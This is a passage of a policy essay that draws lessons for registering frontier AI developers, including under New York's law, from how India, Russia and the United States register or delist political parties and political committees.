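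The Election Commission's guidelines call for removing any party that goes six years without contesting an election. The commission removed 334 parties on 9 August 2025 and 474 more on 18 September. That left 2,046 unrecognised parties, according to Millennium Post's *EC de-lists 474 more registered unrecognised parties for flouting norms* (2025). In six weeks, the commission had removed 28 per cent of the unrecognised parties it started with. It also began proceedings against 359 others, which had failed to submit audited accounts, according to News On AIR's *EC delists 474 Registered Unrecognised Political Parties* (2025).

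It is unclear whether the commission has the power to do this. In 2002 India's Supreme Court held that the commission could deregister a party only in a few exceptional cases, such as registration obtained by fraud, and not for breaking its undertakings. The commission therefore calls the removals "delisting". The difference means little to a delisted party, which still loses its symbol and its tax benefits. South First's *ECI removes 23 registered, unrecognised political parties from Tamil Nadu and Puducherry* (2025) lists what such a party loses under each statute. State officials sent notices and held hearings before the removals, but any appeal goes to the commission that removed the party.

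The six-year test is also a poor way to find fraud. A shell party can keep its tax relief by fielding one candidate with no chance of winning every five years, while an honest party that can't afford an election loses its status. Checking parties' accounts takes longer but is much more likely to expose a party that exists to recycle donations.

### How Russia thinned out its parties

A 2001 Russian law required every party to have at least 10,000 members, and an amendment in December 2004 raised the minimum to 50,000. By then, parties were the only associations that could nominate candidates in federal and regional elections. The table combines counts from the European Court of Human Rights' *Republican Party of Russia v. Russia* (2011) and Lyubarev's *Russia's Party System Following the 2012 Reform*. The last two rows count parties entitled to take part in elections.

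| When | Members required | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | 10,000 | 48 |
| End of 2007 | 50,000 | 15 |
| 2009 to 2011 | 50,000, then 45,000 | 7 |
| July 2015 | 500 | 75 |
| October 2020 | 500 | 42 |

Membership was only one of the obstacles. The number of parties fell from 15 to 7, and Lyubarev attributes much of this to the cost of "free" broadcasting time and newspaper space, which parties had to pay for if they won less than 3 per cent of the vote. Seven of those parties ran up debts they couldn't pay after the 2007 election, and most of the parties that disappeared gave up their status voluntarily.

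The Republican Party of Russia, founded in 1990, said it had 63,926 members. The authorities disagreed, and the Supreme Court dissolved it in March 2007. The party complained that inspectors had questioned members by telephone, intimidated some of them and demanded different documents from each branch. It took its case to the European Court of Human Rights.

Russia's government argued that the minimum membership kept election spending down and prevented a splintered parliament. In its 2011 judgment, the court pointed to other rules that already served both aims. A party received public money only if it won more than 3 per cent of the vote, so small parties cost the state little. To win seats it needed 7 per cent, and unless it already sat in parliament it had to collect 200,000 signatures to get onto the ballot. Officials could judge a party's support better from election results than from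 a yearly inspection of its membership. The court compared 21 European countries and found that 13 set a minimum, from 30 members in Turkey to 25,000 in Romania, while Russia's was the highest in Europe.

The government also said that the party could have become a public association. The court gave this argument no weight, because such an association could not nominate candidates at the federal or regional level, and the party existed largely to nominate them. The court held unanimously that the dissolution had violated freedom of association.

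The dispute had begun over a much smaller matter, the party's request to update its entry on the register after a party conference agreed on some internal changes in December 2005. Officials refused twice and demanded more proof that the conference had met lawfully. The court found that the refusals had no clear basis in law. Russian judges had relied on a provision that was not yet in force when officials refused. Judge Kovler, the only dissenter on this point, thought the party should have corrected its papers and applied again.

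Russia's Supreme Court reversed the dissolution in 2012 and the party got its registration back, according to the Council of Europe's *Republican Party of Russia v. Russia*. Officials now had to give reasons for refusing to register a party and allow it three months to fix any problems. The party later took the name PARNAS. In 2013 it nominated Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Putin, for mayor of Moscow, and he won 27.2 per cent of the vote. The Supreme Court dissolved PARNAS again in 2023.

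### Seventy-five parties and one refusal

In April 2012, after months of mass protests, Russia cut the minimum membership for a political party from 40,000 to 500. People formed nearly 300 organising committees for new parties that year. But the Ministry of Justice kept the power to decide which parties to register, as the Warsaw research institute OSW noted in *The political scene in Russia* (2012).

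Lyubarev thinks the reform was meant to divide the opposition. In the 2011 election, protest voters had gathered behind the few parties left, and with dozens to choose from, they would split their votes. Analysts thought the same at the time. One predicted "a large number of spoilers", parties that exist to take votes from others (The Moscow Times' *Spoiler Parties Sow Confusion* (2012)). The motive is hard to prove, but the ministry's treatment of Navalny fits this reading.

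Navalny had been trying to register a party since 2012. In April 2015 the Justice Ministry cancelled the registration of his Progress Party because it had not registered branches in half of Russia's regions, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Cancels Registration Of Opposition Party*. In 2018 the ministry rejected his application because his team had submitted a list of amendments to the party's charter instead of the whole charter (Meduza's *Russia's Justice Ministry again refuses to register Alexey Navalny's opposition political party* (2018)). In May 2019 he applied to register a party called Russia of the Future. By the end of that month, an unrelated party of that name had appeared on the ministry's list, and in June the ministry refused his application because the name was taken. The Supreme Court dissolved the other party in September 2020 (Meduza's *Russian Supreme Court liquidates Russia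 of the Future* (2020)). By Lyubarev's count, the dissolved party had taken part in elections in just 11 regions.

British law protects party names so that a candidate standing as a "Literal Democrat" can't take votes meant for a Liberal Democrat. Russian officials used a similar rule to keep a well-known politician off the register in favour of a party few people had heard of.

Most of the new parties did very little. A party faced dissolution if it did not take part in enough elections over seven years. It could meet this requirement by standing for regional parliaments in 17 regions. In May 2019 two parties that had each reached 16 met it by entering a by-election for a single seat in Tambov. Both had to submit about a thousand signatures, and one of them then received 92 votes. The court dissolved the United Labour Front because it had contested local elections in only 33 regions and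 needed 43. Lyubarev counts 24 dissolutions for inactivity between June 2019 and September 2020. He concludes that many parties' regional branches had existed only on paper.

The number has continued to fall. In June 2026 Russia had 25 registered parties, 17 of them entitled to take part in elections, according to Kommersant's *17 российских партий допущены к выборам в сентябре 2026 года* (2026). By mid-September, the number of registered parties had fallen to 20.

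A registered party can still be kept off the ballot. Kommersant's *Какие партии в Госдуме и сколько всего партий в России* (2026) explains that registration confirms a party's legal status, while a separate procedure admits its candidates. Yabloko, a liberal opposition party, lost its national list for the September election when the Supreme Court granted a lawsuit by a rival party, Rodina. Ten lists remained. According to *Russia's election commission removes Yabloko party from State Duma federal ballot* (Teslova, 2026), the electoral commission called this the lowest number ever, but the figures it gave show only seven in 2011.

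### American groups that need not register

American federal law defines a political committee as any group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence a federal election. A committee has to register with the Federal Election Commission, name a treasurer and report everyone who gives it more than $200 a year. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court worried that this definition would cover groups that merely discuss public issues, so it limited the term to groups that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is to nominate or elect candidates.

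Nobody has set the share of a group's spending that makes a purpose major, and the commission decides case by case. The American Action Network, a conservative non-profit, spent about $27 million in the two years to June 2011. It spent roughly $4 million of this on messages that openly urged people to vote for or against a candidate, and nearly $14 million more on advertisements that named candidates shortly before an election without saying how to vote. Election spending was 15 per cent of the total if only the first kind counts, and about two thirds if both do.

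Three of the six commissioners thought the group need not register. An investigation requires four votes, so the commission dismissed the complaint. In 2016, five years after the spending, a federal judge ruled that the three had been wrong to exclude all advertisements of the second kind. An appeals court held in 2021 that judges generally can't review such a dismissal if the commissioners also rely on their discretion over which cases to pursue, which makes the definition even harder to enforce.

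Anyone, registered or not, who spends more than $250 in a year on independent messages for or against a federal candidate must report the spending. Voters can then see that an unregistered group paid for an advertisement, but they often can't find out who funded the group. Registration doesn't always reveal the original donors either. A super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums for independent spending, must register and name its donors, but a donor can itself be a non-profit that doesn't name its own donors.

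A group may also have good reason to keep its supporters' names from officials. In 1956 Alabama sued the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for working in the state without registering as an out-of-state corporation, which an ordinary, non-political company law required. The state also demanded a list of the NAACP's members. The Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that the NAACP did not have to hand over the list, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence.

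### What could play the part of the ballot?

A party must be on the ballot to win office, and officials check every name before it goes on. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is the right to sell access to its model, and China already makes that right conditional on filing. But a developer that keeps its model to itself has no reason to seek that right, just as a British pressure group that doesn't want a seat has no reason to register as a party.

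Governments could offer AI developers other benefits for registering, but India's experience suggests avoiding benefits that are useful to anybody. Tax relief or a grant, for example, would attract companies that have never trained a large model. A better benefit would be one that only a frontier developer could use, such as permission to rent enough chips for a frontier training run.

Returning officers are effective gatekeepers partly because they have little to decide. They check a name against a list and look for a certificate, without judging whether the party deserves votes. A cloud company that checked developers' registration numbers would have an equally simple job. But a developer that owns its chips could avoid this check because it doesn't need a cloud company.

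The American test is more directly relevant to AI law, because some AI rules also depend on purpose, such as New York's exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could give fifty corporate customers early access, collect their comments and call them all evaluators. Like the commissioners, a regulator would then have to judge purpose, in this case by deciding how much commercial use makes it commercial. Experts can also dispute the count of training operations, but two of them working from the same records should get similar answers.

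### Keeping the list up to date

New York is unlikely to end up with a register like India's, because few companies pass its thresholds. Registrants also share the cost of the office, so a company that has stopped building models has a reason to ask to leave, whereas an inactive Indian party could stay on the register and keep its tax exemptions.

New York's law could still leave old names on the list, because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that trained one in 2026 and then abandoned AI might have to renew its statement in 2036, if it still earned enough from other products. Officials could deal with this by asking each company every year whether it still trains or runs such a model. They should not require a minimum amount of activity to stay registered, since the Russian parties in Tambov show that an organisation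 can easily produce some. More importantly, a developer that has stopped training may still hold dangerous weights, so the office would want to keep its contact details.

If a much lower threshold required small developers to register, many would fold, merge or change their names within a few years, and officials would spend more of their time tracking them down. India's commission needed a nationwide exercise to remove 808 names, even though it kept the list itself.

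### Refusal by paperwork

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in a passage quoted in the Strasbourg judgment that refusing registration is "often a convenient way for the authorities to get rid of a competitor". AI developers do not compete with governments for office, but a government may resent a company for other reasons, for instance because its chatbot embarrasses a minister or it has turned down a military contract. An official who can refuse a licence on grounds as vague as "safety" can punish such a company without admitting the reason.

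New York's AI office has no express power to refuse to register a developer, but the Russian cases show that officials may not need one. Russian officials kept parties off the register, or kept their entries out of date, by asking for a fuller charter or more proof about a conference. New York's office can decide what a disclosure statement must contain, so a hostile official could keep calling a company's statement incomplete and then treat the company as unregistered.

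A fixed list of documents, written reasons and a right to correct mistakes while continuing to operate would help, but none of these is enough without independent courts. Russian law already listed every document a new party had to submit and forbade officials to demand others. After 2012 it also required reasons for a refusal, but officials still refused to register Navalny's party. An American developer could expect a fairer hearing, but it might come too late for a start-up that is paying for idle chips.

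Rivals may misuse the procedure too. Rodina needed only a successful lawsuit to remove Yabloko from the national ballot. If an AI law let anyone challenge a developer's licence in court, a large company could use lawsuits to delay a smaller one. Legislators could instead let outsiders report suspected faults and let the regulator decide whether to suspend a licence.

The comparison with political parties does not rule out all licensing. Refusing to register a party takes away part of its supporters' say in how they are governed, so courts allow it only for something as serious as advocating violence. Refusing to license a developer may protect people from a dangerous model they never chose to use, so the grounds can reasonably be wider, but they still need to be specific enough for a judge to check.

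### Parties have stronger rights than companies

The European Court of Human Rights required "convincing and compelling reasons" for restricting a party because democracy depends on parties. A company that sells a chatbot can't make that claim. Figueroa's victory applies even less to AI developers, since it rested on citizens' right to vote, and the Supreme Court of Canada did not decide the question of freedom of association. Governments therefore have more freedom to impose registration on AI companies than on parties, though a rule that restricts publishing model weights may face free speech objections.

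Informal developers may have a better claim than companies. If Lantern's volunteers modify models because they believe everyone should be free to use AI without a corporation's permission, they have a cause as well as a technical project. A state that demanded their names might then have to show why it needed them. A rule that required one contact person would be easier to defend than one that required every member's name, and it would give officials most of what they need.

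The largest difference is that a developer can continue its main work after a refusal or a missed filing, while a party cannot. A Russian party that lost its status in 2007 could no longer run for parliament, which was its main purpose. Its members stayed in politics, and some later got onto the ballot another way, as Navalny did through PARNAS. A developer in the same position keeps its chips, staff and model weights. It can go on training, use the model internally, and perhaps sell the results through a registered company. If a legislature raised New York's threshold to 10^27 operations, the developers below it would drop off the register and carry on as before.

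Parties are also easy to find without a register, because they have to be known to win votes. Journalists could list most of Russia's serious opposition parties in 2007, whether or not the ministry had registered them. Party registration is therefore a poor guide to whether regulators could use a register to find a developer that benefits from staying unknown.
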